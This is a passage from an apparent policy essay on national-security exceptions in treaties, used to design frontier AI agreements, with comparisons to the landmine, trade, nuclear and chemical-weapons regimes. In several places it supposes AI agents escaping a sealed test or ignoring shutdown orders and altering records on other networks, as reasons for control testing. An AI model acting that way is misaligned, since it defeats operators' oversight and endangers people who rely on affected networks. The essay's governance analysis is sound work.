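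A little more flexibility might not have been enough to bring the United States in. Clinton's late offer suggests that he himself might have signed, but he might not have been able to deliver on it. The Financial Times, as summarised by RFE/RL, said that the offer had strained his relations with the heads of the armed services, and that his refusal to sign averted a clash with them. An American campaigner for the ban told The Spokesman-Review that the administration "never went in with anything acceptable to the other countries" and probably knew it. Even if Clinton had signed, ratification would have been uncertain. He signed the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996, and the Senate voted it down in 1999.

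A deferral makes sense only if the cost of compliance falls before the deferral ends. The Americans argued that it would for landmines, because the Pentagon would find other weapons. In the worked example, A's cost of covering its security work would have to fall from 40 to below 25 before A would stay in after the deferral ended. Otherwise, A would use the exception for nine years and then leave. An AI deferral might have a better chance than the landmine one if engineers learn to test models on classified networks more cheaply.

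It was reasonable for the other governments to go ahead without the United States. Mines killed or maimed about 26,000 people a year, mostly in some fifty developing countries recovering from war, according to The Irish Times' *Oslo conference adopts draft treaty on landmines without US approval*. Much of the benefit would come from changes in those countries and their suppliers, so the United States was not like state A. A British diplomat still thought the treaty would have been stronger with American support. RFE/RL (1997) noted that Russia, India and China had not attended. With frontier AI, most of the dangerous activity takes place in the country that may refuse to join, so a treaty without it would lose far more.

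The landmine treaty's refusal of exceptions caused problems later. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia. The treaty allows no reservations, so they could not suspend the ban temporarily and had to withdraw altogether, with six months' notice. Rosendorff and Milner would predict such withdrawals when escape is too burdensome. An escape clause with a penalty for using it might have let Finland lay mines on its eastern border while it kept its duties not to export them and to report on its stocks.

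Defenders of the strict version can reply that it lasted a long time. Finland and Poland were members from 2012, and the Baltic states for longer. A Korean exception in 1997 would have encouraged every country with a dangerous border to ask for one, probably including Finland. It also makes little difference to people living near such a border whether the mines are there under an exception or after a withdrawal. But the strict treaty lost members when they began to prepare for a possible war, which is also when governments would be most likely to rush military AI into service.

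The two governments behind the September call on frontier models are Norway, which hosted the Oslo talks, and Finland, which has left the treaty. Finnish diplomats, at least, should readily accept that an agreement has to survive a decade of poor security.

### The cluster-munitions ban

Norway also began the process that led to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The United States did not take part in the negotiations, but several of its allies did, including Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan. They worried that their soldiers could be prosecuted for fighting alongside Americans who used these weapons.

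Article 21 addresses that problem by letting a party take part in military operations with a country outside the treaty, even if that country might do things the treaty forbids. British officers can therefore serve at a joint headquarters with Americans who may fire cluster shells. A party still may not use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions itself, or expressly ask for their use when the choice of weapon is entirely its own. It must also encourage other states to join and do its best to discourage them from using the weapons.

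The exception in Article 21 was written for allies of the United States, which stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty and began sending the weapons to Ukraine in 2023. It made joining easier for Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan, and all four joined. Critics think the exception gave up too much, because its wording leaves parties arguing over questions such as whether they may let a non-party keep its stocks on their territory. Judged by participation alone, though, Article 21 probably gained more than it lost, since it let these countries renounce cluster munitions while remaining US allies.

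A frontier AI agreement could borrow the idea if the United States refuses to join. Norway could promise to test all its own military agents and never to ask an ally to use an untested one, and its forces could still work alongside American units that made no such promise. However, an American cluster shell doesn't make Norwegian shells less reliable, whereas a faulty American agent on a shared network could damage Norwegian systems. The clause would therefore need to specify which systems may connect to each other, and the Americans might dislike that condition more than the treaty itself.

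Article 21 also offered no exception to a member that wanted the weapons for itself. Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention in March 2025.

### Whether concessions brought the United States in

The Council of Europe's AI convention makes a third case, and there the United States did sign.

| Agreement | Concession | Who wanted it | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
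| Landmine ban, 1997 | None on Korea | The United States | Refused to sign |
| Cluster-munitions ban, 2008 | Joint operations with non-parties | Its allies | Stayed out |
| AI convention, 2024 | Flexible rules for private companies | The United States and several allies | Signed, has not ratified |
| AI convention, 2024 | Exclusion of national security | The EU | The same |

Only the concession on companies may have attracted an American signature, and the Biden administration may have wanted to sign some version of the treaty anyway. The security exclusion can't be credited with the signature, because by the best account of the talks the Americans had argued against a broad one. None of the three treaties tested whether the United States would join after being given a security exception it had demanded, so the record doesn't show that such an offer would fail, but it gives little reason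 to expect success.

Allies could avoid giving up coverage before the United States joins by agreeing strict rules among themselves and putting the security exclusion in a separate protocol, open only to a state that has ratified the civil rules. If the United States ratified, it would get its exclusion. If it did not, the others would lose no coverage of their own security work. In the example, that would keep the 7.5 units that B and C lose when they adopt a general exclusion and A still stays out. The AI convention instead offers the exclusion to every party from the start. Governments in B's position would probably be the first to oppose such a protocol, since they would have to admit that they wanted the exclusion for themselves.

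## Where the boundary lies and who decides

A protocol that exempts a state's security work has to define security work, and someone has to apply the definition. This is harder for frontier AI than for landmines, because one model can do civil and military jobs at once.

Suppose an American developer sells the same general-purpose model to four Dutch customers. A hospital uses it to summarise patient records, a police force to find links between burglaries, the intelligence service to read intercepted messages, and the army to plan supply convoys. The army later retrains its copy to find weaknesses in an enemy's networks. Suppose also that the Netherlands and its allies have agreed on two system rules. Whoever builds or adapts a frontier model must test that its operators can shut it down, and whoever runs one must report serious incidents.

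### Four ways to draw the line

A purpose-based exception exempts any activity that serves national security from the agreement's duties, whoever carries it out. A user-based exception exempts everything done by certain bodies, such as the army. A system-based exception exempts particular models or products, perhaps through a classified list. An information-based exception exempts nobody from the duties but lets governments withhold certain facts.

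| Stage | Purpose | User | System | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model for general sale | Duties apply | Duties apply | Duties apply | Duties apply |
| The army tests in secret whether the model can attack networks | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if the test version is on the list | Duties apply, results stay secret |
| The intelligence service uses the model for its payroll | Duties apply | Exempt | Exempt if the model is on the list | Duties apply |
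| The developer sells the model to all four customers | Duties apply to the developer | Duties apply to the developer | Duties apply unless the model is on the list | Duties apply |
| The army retrains its copy | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if the new version is on the list | Duties apply, details stay secret |

The choice of test makes little difference while the developer is training a model for general use, but it matters once a security body starts to test, use or change the model.

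The user test is the easiest to apply, since a government can publish the names of the exempt bodies. But it exempts even a model that one of those bodies uses for payroll, which has no secrets that justify skipping safety testing, and it doesn't cover a private contractor that reads intercepted messages for the intelligence service. The purpose test handles both cases better, but often only the people claiming the exception know what they are using the model for.

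A list of exempt systems would work well for missile guidance software, which has one use. It would work badly for a model used by both an army and a hospital, because listing the model would exempt the hospital's use as well as the army's, and leaving it off would exempt neither. The government could list only the army's retrained version, but it would then have to decide how much retraining makes a new system.

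### The AI Act, stage by stage

The EU's AI Act sets a strict purpose test, excluding only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes. Applying this test to the Dutch example gives a different answer at almost every stage.

A developer barely needs a security exclusion during training and laboratory testing. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, explain that the EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. This exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a town that wants to try out facial recognition on volunteers during carnival has to comply with the act or use one of its special testing schemes. An AI agent that escapes from a sealed test does not fit either category well,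 because its developer planned a laboratory test but the agent ended up operating in real-world conditions.

The law is less clear when an organisation builds a model and uses it only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that the act arguably covers internal systems, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. The Commission's guidelines take a similar view of systems that public authorities develop in-house. But the act treats models separately from the systems built on them. The text in INNOQ's *Article 2* covers those who place general-purpose models on the market and doesn't mention putting a model into service. The European Commission's *General FAQ* partly closes this gap by extending the rules to models used internally if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. If the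 Dutch intelligence service trained its own model to read messages, that would affect people's rights, so only the security exclusion would keep the model outside the act.

The exclusion may not cover models at all. The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* excludes "AI systems", whereas the research exclusion in the same article covers both systems and models. A lawyer could argue that the legislators deliberately chose not to exclude models here. The other side would cite the first sentence of the same paragraph, under which the act does not affect member states' powers over national security. That reply seems strong for a model that a security service builds for itself, but weaker for a company that sells models to armies.

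When the developer sells one model to all four customers, the model's purposes are not exclusively military or national security, so the developer has to comply with the act. For the most capable models, the European Commission lists duties to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The intelligence service and the army can still use what they bought without following the act, but the police must follow it, as must Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies.

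Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, says in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Tech Policy Press) that the act does not explicitly address such dual-use systems. The Commission relies on recital 24, which does address them but is not binding.

In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou expects companies that serve both markets to develop at least two types of system, one that complies with the act and one that does not. This seems too strong, because a developer could sell the compliant version to everyone. It would need a second version only if a security customer wanted something the act restricts. Some customers do want their own versions, such as Claude Gov, but the commercial model underneath would still have to comply if the developer sold it in Europe.

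The Dutch army does not have to follow the civil rules, and how much it benefits from them depends on how companies comply. Schwab and colleagues describe two views. In the first, a developer can keep the same trained model everywhere and change only the paperwork for each market. In the second, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so customising them for each market would cost too much. If the second view is right, the army gets most of the benefit of the civil rules.

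Under the *General FAQ*, a customer who fine-tunes a model takes on the duties of a model provider only in exceptional cases, and an army retraining a model for its own use has a military purpose anyway. But if the army then lends the retrained model to a water company to look for flaws in the software that runs the pumps, the Commission's guidelines bring the system under the act, even if the civilian use is temporary. The water company would have to check beforehand that the system complies, and it may not have time to do that if it is under attack.

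### Where security ends

Even a clear purpose test needs a definition of national security. The EU's Court of Justice has described it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for example against terrorism. Road safety and the administration of justice fall outside it. But EU law defines public security, which is police work, in much the same terms. The court separates the two by the seriousness and circumstances of the threat. Vogiatzoglou takes this to mean that a national-security threat is severe and either present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is general and permanent. She points out that a company can't apply that distinction when it puts a product on the market. The Dutch police would also find it hard to apply during a burglary investigation if they discovered that the stolen goods were detonators.

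It is also unclear which activities count as military. ECNL (2022), a civil-society law centre, asked whether "military purposes" in the draft act would include peacekeeping and post-conflict stabilisation. The final wording adds defence and national security, which partly answers the question. A field hospital on a peacekeeping mission that uses the same model as a hospital at home would still be hard to classify.

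Vogiatzoglou also reads the court's 2020 ruling on telephone and internet records as limiting the national-security exception to purely governmental activity. If the court agreed with her, the act might again cover a contractor that runs the model for the Dutch intelligence service. Until someone brings a case, she writes, the European Commission and national authorities oversee the exclusion, and national approaches could differ significantly. Data-protection law may apply in the meantime, for instance if the messages came from a telephone company.

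### Purpose suits use rules better than system rules

Purpose matters most in a rule about how a model may be used, but it matters less in a rule about shutting the model down. If the army's copy of the model, which plans convoys, does not stop when ordered and starts changing records on other networks, it endangers the people who depend on those networks as much as the hospital's copy would by doing the same.

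One customer's good experience doesn't help much either. Schwab and colleagues note that a model's capabilities are not visible from any single application. The hospital could use the model to summarise records for a year without discovering a fault that appears only when the model has access to a network. The EU's rules for commercial models reflect this. The European Commission expects developers of the riskiest models to consider how autonomously the models can act, as well as what customers intend to do with them.

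However, system rules cover two kinds of test, and the argument works only for misuse tests, which check whether the model would help someone do harm. The hospital's copy should refuse to write an attack on a power station, but the army retrained its copy partly so that it would not refuse. Making the army's copy pass the same misuse test would be pointless, so an exception by purpose is reasonable. The other kind, control tests, check whether operators can stop a model and keep it inside the limits they set. The army's purpose is a reason for more control testing, because an agent that is good at breaking into networks will do more damage if it escapes its operators' control.

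The best opposing argument is that tests and reports can reveal military capability. If the army published its model's score against a certain make of industrial controller, an enemy would know which controllers to repair. A description of the shutdown mechanism might help the enemy trigger it. Even a notice without details can reveal information. If the Netherlands reports an incident on a military network two days after a rival finds an intruder in its own, the rival may well connect the two. And a duty to report the existence of every frontier model would expose a secret programme even before any questions about the model's capabilities.

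These are strong reasons to limit who receives a report, but they don't excuse the army from running the test. It could keep the results and tell its partners only that it had run the test. Incidents are harder to handle because the army may want to hide the same details its partners need. If its agent breaks into a Norwegian port, the port's engineers need to know how it got in. Once they repair the flaw, the army may also lose a way into an enemy's systems. A government could reasonably delay such a report during a war, but in peacetime it would be asking Norway to leave its port exposed to protect a Dutch weapon.

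So the purpose test suits rules on use and tests for misuse, while control tests and incident reports need an exception based on information. Someone still has to judge whether a government is using either exception honestly.

### "Which it considers necessary"

Trade lawyers have argued for decades about where security exceptions end and who decides. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, contains a security exception. In the text reproduced in Global Trade Relations' *Russia*, paragraph (a) lets a country withhold any information whose disclosure "it considers contrary to its essential security interests". Paragraph (b) lets it take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three circumstances: the action relates to nuclear materials, it relates to arms and military supplies,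 or the country takes it in time of war or another "emergency in international relations".

The dispute is about which questions the words "it considers" let a government decide for itself. They clearly let it decide whether its action is necessary. If they also let it decide whether there is an emergency, the exception is wholly self-judging.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the treaty, sends disputes to panels of experts. A panel first ruled on this question in 2019. Russia had restricted road and rail freight from Ukraine that crossed its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and Ukraine complained. Russia offered no detailed defence. It argued that once it had invoked Article XXI, the panel could only take note of the fact. The United States, which joined the case as a third party, also argued that the panel could not review the claim. The panel disagreed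 with both and worked through these steps:

1. The panel, not the government, decides whether there is a war or emergency. An emergency means something like armed conflict or a serious crisis, and political or economic differences are not enough.
2. The government must have acted during that emergency.
3. It must state its security interest in good faith, and specifically enough to show that the interest is genuine.
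4. The measure must have a believable connection with that interest. Mayer Brown (2019) quotes the panel's phrase for this, a "minimum requirement of plausibility".
5. If the measure passes, the government alone decides whether it was necessary.

Russia won. The panel found an emergency from public evidence, including UN resolutions and other countries' sanctions, and it thought the freight restrictions could plausibly protect Russia's interests, which is an easy test to pass. *Separating the political from the economic* criticises this fourth step as circular and argues that the panel should have assessed the restrictions more strictly.

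The first step is harder to pass, as the United States found in December 2022. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had complained about its extra tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* reports that the United States described the world's oversupply of steel as an emergency. The panels accepted that a government has wide discretion over what is necessary, but held that one of the three listed circumstances must actually exist. According to Kobayashi's summary of the Chinese case in *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*, an emergency must be at least comparable to war in its gravity, and the oversupply of steel did not meet that standard.

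### Washington's answer

The Biden administration rejected the rulings the same day. The Office of the US Trade Representative said that the United States "will not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels" and ruled out removing the tariffs (USTR 2022). The United States then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had not functioned since December 2019 because the United States would not agree to new members, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*. The appeal put the rulings on hold indefinitely because there was nobody to hear it, as the law firm Wiley explained in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*.

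The Trump administration's *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) asks members to adopt a binding interpretation under which each country decides both whether its action is necessary and whether the listed circumstances exist. A panel would only record that a country had invoked the exception. This is close to what Russia asked for in 2019. The paper argues that litigation is futile because no ruling will change a government's view of its own security. The tariffs are decent evidence for that, though the United States had helped to make the rulings ineffective.

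In December 2024 the Biden administration had made a similar proposal. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) explains that it differed by pointing injured countries to a "non-violation" complaint. In such a complaint, a country argues that it has lost a benefit it was entitled to expect, without claiming that anyone broke the rules. It may get compensation or withdraw something of equal value, and nobody has to decide whether the security claim was true. It is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports this part, because the security section of its proposal does not mention it.

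### Applying this to AI principles without a tribunal

None of the declarations on frontier AI has a panel, so nobody can rule that a government's claim of an emergency is wrong. The 2019 steps are still useful because they divide one vague claim into questions that a partner can ask. If the Dutch army doesn't report the port incident, Norway can ask whether there was a conflict at the time, what interest the silence protects, and how silence protects it, and can leave the Dutch to judge whether silence is necessary. An agreement could help by listing the circumstances in which a government may delay a report, as paragraph (b) does.

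Copying Article XXI word for word would be a mistake. The 2019 and 2022 panel rulings interpreted paragraph (b), which covers actions and lists the circumstances in which the exception applies. Paragraph (a), which covers information, has no such list. A state could refuse an ally's request for an incident report under paragraph (a), where it has the most freedom and those rulings help the ally least.

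Tariffs and blocked lorries also have the advantage of being visible. Ukraine knew that its freight had stopped, and Norway's exporters knew what they were paying, but Norway might never find out whose agent had been in its port.

Rebalancing could carry over quite well to AI safety agreements. If the Netherlands suspended its reporting duty, Norway could stop sharing its own test results until reports resumed, without accusing an ally of lying. Norway would have to be careful not to withhold a warning that Dutch hospitals needed.

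### Who could judge

| Judge | Information it needs | Why a government might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The state alone | Only its own files | Every other member gets the same freedom |
| A domestic court or inspector | Classified test results, logs and reasons for secrecy | Delay, leaks and interference with commanders |
| Allies reviewing one another | Notice of each use, the duty suspended and a short reason | Allies may leak, or may be commercial rivals |
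| An international panel | Evidence of an emergency and of a plausible link to it | Outsiders would rule on its security |

Leaving the decision to the state that invokes the exception is the simplest arrangement and protects secrets best, but it gives every other state the same right. If the United States can declare an incident on its networks exempt, so can Bahrain, which signed both of the autumn declarations. The United States has accepted this consequence in trade disputes, where it opposed review of Russia's national-security claim as well as its own.

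A domestic inspector is the only outsider likely to see enough to judge necessity. A Dutch inspector could read the logs of the port incident, question the engineers and ask whether the army needed six months of silence or only a week. The risk is that the inspector will defer too much. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court in Washington accepted the defence department's fears on thin evidence. Writing in Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou expects the EU's exclusion to depend on the political will of those who interpret it, and cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent for broad security claims. Norway would have to trust that the inspector was independent.

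Peer review would give Norway a direct role, but the trade system's record is discouraging. WTO members must report their subsidies every two years, but according to the American paper, which cites British figures, 113 members, more than two-thirds, had not submitted their 2025 reports by the final committee meeting of that year. About half had not submitted those for 2023 or 2021. The only penalty was criticism from other members, which the United States considers too weak. It proposes treating reported measures better than unreported ones. A country that failed to report would first get a chance to correct the omission, and any response would have to be proportionate to the harm. A dozen AI allies would probably do better than the whole WTO, because a missing report would be easier to notice in a small group. They would do better still if members that failed to report lost access to shared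 test results.

An international panel would be the most independent of the four. It would not always need secret evidence, since the 2019 panel relied on public evidence of the emergency, but it would have much less evidence about an AI incident known to only one government. European governments already accept the European Court of Human Rights as an international judge of security claims, though Babická and Giacomin observe that the court has been inconsistent in how much latitude it gives them. Those cases concern people's rights, and governments may be less willing to let a panel decide what they owe one another after an accident.

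Norway and the Netherlands could divide the review of a Dutch secrecy claim. A Dutch inspector would decide whether secrecy was necessary, and Norway would receive a notice that the exception was in use, with enough explanation to judge whether the claim was plausible. The United States would probably reject an inspector's ruling if it had any international duty to obey it. It might accept the notice, since its own trade proposal lets a panel record that a country has invoked the exception. But in a trade dispute, the other side already knows about the measure and has complained about it. An ally would often first learn of an AI incident from the notice, so agreeing to send one would concede more than agreeing to the panel's record.

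## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Norway learns from an incident notice only what the Dutch army chose to include. To check whether the notice is true, or whether the army kept quiet about other incidents, Norway would have to send engineers to inspect the army's computers. The engineers might also see which networks the army plans to attack and how weak its own defences are. Arms-control negotiators have faced this problem for a century and have sometimes solved it.

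### When an inspection deal is possible

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a formal model to describe the problem. One state could arm in secret, and another wants to make sure it doesn't. For a deal between them to work, monitoring must detect cheating often enough to make it unattractive, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the deal.

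The first requirement is an inequality:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side measures the temptation to cheat. It is the chance λ that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, times the gain G from succeeding rather than being caught, minus the cost k of trying. The left-hand side measures what a cheating state could lose. S is the total value the deal saves the two states, which is the most a state can gain by complying. The cheating state loses S if its effort succeeds and becomes known, or if monitors detect the effort before it is finished, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future.

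Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, G is 50, k is 1, S is 8, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. Monitors then have to detect cheating at least 44% of the time. If spies and satellites detect only 20%, the state has to let inspectors in. Whether it can do so safely depends on the second requirement. If inspections that detect 30% of cheating already reveal enough to make an attack attractive, no deal is possible. If that point comes at 60%, any inspections that detect between 44% and 60% of cheating will work. If the temptation to cheat were smaller, with G at 30, a detection rate of 17% would be enough, and the two states could rely on spying alone.

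The historical cases fit this fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. They failed to limit air forces, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. In the 1980s the Americans proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after American officials devised a narrower check. A sensor at one missile factory would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

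Iraq is the worst case. After the Gulf War it obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, because it feared the United States would use the information to help overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but it no longer had them.

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, which are not large objects and are hard to tell apart from civilian technology. Frontier models pose the same two problems. An army can copy a model onto another set of machines without anyone outside noticing, and its copy may be almost identical to the one a hospital uses.

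### How much of this applies to allies

The theory is about adversaries, but Norway will not attack the Netherlands whatever its engineers learn. If inspections give the monitoring state no advantage in a conflict, a deal is always possible in the model, because the inspected state can allow as much access as necessary without risk. The temptation to cheat is also smaller, because an army that skips a shutdown test saves some time and money but gains no power over Norway.

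But allies have other reasons to hold back. A rival's spies may steal one ally's secrets from another, and sharing the information can also damage the alliance. In the early 1930s, British ministers opposed inspections partly because France would have seen how low British military stocks had fallen. Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help defend France, and the French might have stopped believing the promise. A general whose AI agents keep failing their control tests might similarly worry about what partners would think.

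Members of the Five Eyes alliance already clear one another's staff and protect one another's secrets, which makes inspection easier to arrange. But each service chooses what intelligence it shares, so this cooperation doesn't show that a service would let a partner's inspectors choose what to look at.

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from Britain's AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI's director had already told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given its Mythos 5.1 model to any organisation outside the United States. The request suggests that American trust has limits even when the models are commercial and the partner is Britain, America's closest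 intelligence partner. But a senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems first, so the worry may have been about flaws the models could find rather than about British intentions.

By October, AISI again had access to the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, avoided calling the arrangement permanent. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed," he said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

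### The American exclusion from nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states without nuclear weapons are not building them. The United States has nuclear weapons and is not required to accept inspections, but it accepts some voluntarily. Its main agreement with the IAEA dates from 1980, and an Additional Protocol, which it signed in 1998, gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

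The national-security exclusion in Article 1.b of the American protocol lets the United States refuse to apply the protocol where this would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to related locations and information, according to the State Department's analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. The text is otherwise nearly identical to the standard protocol for states without nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Protocol*.

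Congress made the option mandatory for some sites. The US Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities* (section 8161 of Title 22) bars officials from declaring to the IAEA, or opening to its inspection under the protocol, any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national-security significance. Those two departments run the nuclear forces and the weapons laboratories, so the exclusion covers the sites an adversary would most like to see.

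Inspectors can still visit civil reactors and fuel plants, and the U.S. government reports where these are and what nuclear material enters and leaves the country. However, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol Bulletin* (2008), the United States decides which facilities are eligible. Under the 1980 agreement, it can also remove a facility from the list as it sees fit.

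In the 1960s, before the exclusion existed, West Germany, Japan and others complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not American competitors. President Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civil plants to inspection. The exclusion itself seems to have caused little trouble, probably because nobody was trying to find out whether the United States had nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would be different because allies want to know whether American agencies can control their AI agents, and a similar exclusion would hide the systems they are worried about.

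### Nuclear submarines and paragraph 14

Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, lets states without nuclear weapons use nuclear material for some military purposes, such as powering a submarine. The state tells the agency about the activity and promises not to make weapons with the material. The two then agree on when normal inspections stop. The agency must know the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, but it doesn't approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

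Australia intends to use this provision for the nuclear-powered submarines it is acquiring under AUKUS, its defence partnership with Britain and the United States. The three countries' agreement on naval propulsion took effect in January 2025 and allows no transfer of nuclear material or equipment until Australia has an arrangement with the IAEA, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna. Talks on that arrangement were still under way in June 2026, so the precedent is incomplete.

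The arrangement would presumably keep the reactor's design and the submarines' movements secret. The partners say that throughout the submarines' lives, the IAEA will still be able to verify that Australia has not diverted declared material, has not misused declared facilities, and has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

China, the main critic, objects to the transfer of weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons and wants all IAEA members to have a say in the terms. Critics can also object that Australia and the agency are negotiating in confidence. The UK government's *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2025) answers that nobody will bypass the agency's board, because the director general will send it the finished arrangement for "appropriate action". That is a fair answer about procedure, though "appropriate action" could mean a vote or merely taking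 note.

The useful part of paragraph 14 for AI is the requirement that a state declare the withdrawal. The Dutch army could tell its partners that it had taken one version of a model out of the common testing rules, and the rules would apply again when it lent that version to a water company. But uranium is easier to account for than a model. Inspectors can measure how much uranium is missing from a civil plant, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so there is no missing quantity to measure.

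### Managed access and the American veto

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than either nuclear text, because any member may request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. In return, Article IX lets the inspected state protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Paragraph 48 of Part X of the verification annex lists ways to do this, known as managed access. The state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random to inspect.

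A state that withholds full access has to make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way. For instance, it might lift part of the cover on a machine that it won't let inspectors examine in full. In principle, inspectors can therefore still check a secret site for chemical weapons. The method has had little real testing, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

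The US Code's *National security exception* (2019), section 6727 of Title 22, lets the president refuse any inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention that he determines "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States", although the convention gives inspected states no such veto. The 1998 act that contains this section also prevents the convention's inspectorate from sending samples out of the country for analysis.

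The recorded objections come mainly from the convention's American supporters. They argued that a veto would violate one of the convention's basic premises and that other countries might copy it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The second argument also applies to AI inspections, for the same reason it applies to a self-judging clause.

### What an ally could check without seeing the model

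The missile sensor worked because it answered only one question. Negotiators of an AI agreement could look for similarly narrow questions, and researchers have begun to list the options. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adapts a framework the IAEA uses and breaks verification into smaller goals. The paper looks for AI activities that leave a recognisable "fingerprint" or need a resource that outsiders can count. It also considers systems that would depend entirely on whistleblowers or on intelligence agencies.

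An army could support its claim that it ran a test with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file gives a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. On the day of the test, the Dutch army, for example, would send Norway one hash of the model and another of the test log. Norway would learn little from them except the date. If an evaluator visited later, she could recalculate both hashes and see whether the army had swapped the model or rewritten the log. The hashes cannot show that the test was any good or that the army didn't invent the log, so somebody still has to repeat some of the tests.

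Incident reporting is harder to check, because no record can prove that nothing happened. An agreement could require a senior officer to sign a statement every three months giving the number of incidents, even if it is zero. If a whistleblower or damage to a port later revealed an unreported incident, the false statement would be a definite breach. An evaluator could also compare a random sample of the agents' logs with the incident reports. Allies can do part of this checking without any access. Norway, for example, can see intrusions into its own networks and ask whether the Dutch army has reported them.

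Computing power is the easiest of the three to measure from outside. Large data centres need many chips and a lot of electricity, and their buildings are visible in satellite images. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that work without a state's permission from those that need its cooperation, much as Coe and Vaynman do. Measuring the total computing power used doesn't reveal what the chips were calculating, which protects secrets but makes the measurement less useful. It could help detect a secret programme to train a frontier model from scratch, but would probably miss an army that buys a finished model and retrains it, because retraining can use a small fraction of the computing power.

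| What the ally wants to know | What it would see | What has been shown to work |
|---|---|---|
| Did the army run the test? | A date and two hashes, plus a few repeated tests | Hashes are routine in computing, but their use between governments for AI is a proposal |
| Did it report its incidents? | Signed totals and a sample of logs | Audits of this kind are common in other fields, but for military AI they are a proposal |
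| How much computing did it use? | Chip numbers, power use, perhaps readings from meters on the chips | Outsiders can make rough estimates, but secure meters that rival states would trust are a proposal |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres could often substitute for them. This is encouraging for commercial data centres but less so for classified ones, where technical solutions are attractive because governments don't want to let inspectors in.

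### What the institutes have tested together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator.

The network had run three joint testing exercises by July 2025. One tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The latest was about AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. AISI's list of participants names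 nine of the ten members, all except the United States.

These exercises help evaluators make their results comparable. Two institutes can get different scores from the same model if they use different settings or put different amounts of effort into drawing out its abilities. The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers both problems and how to keep logs. Canada's institute published a companion piece recommending that evaluators be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous material, such as weapons data or ways to defeat a model's safeguards. Evaluators could divide information from a military test in much the same way.

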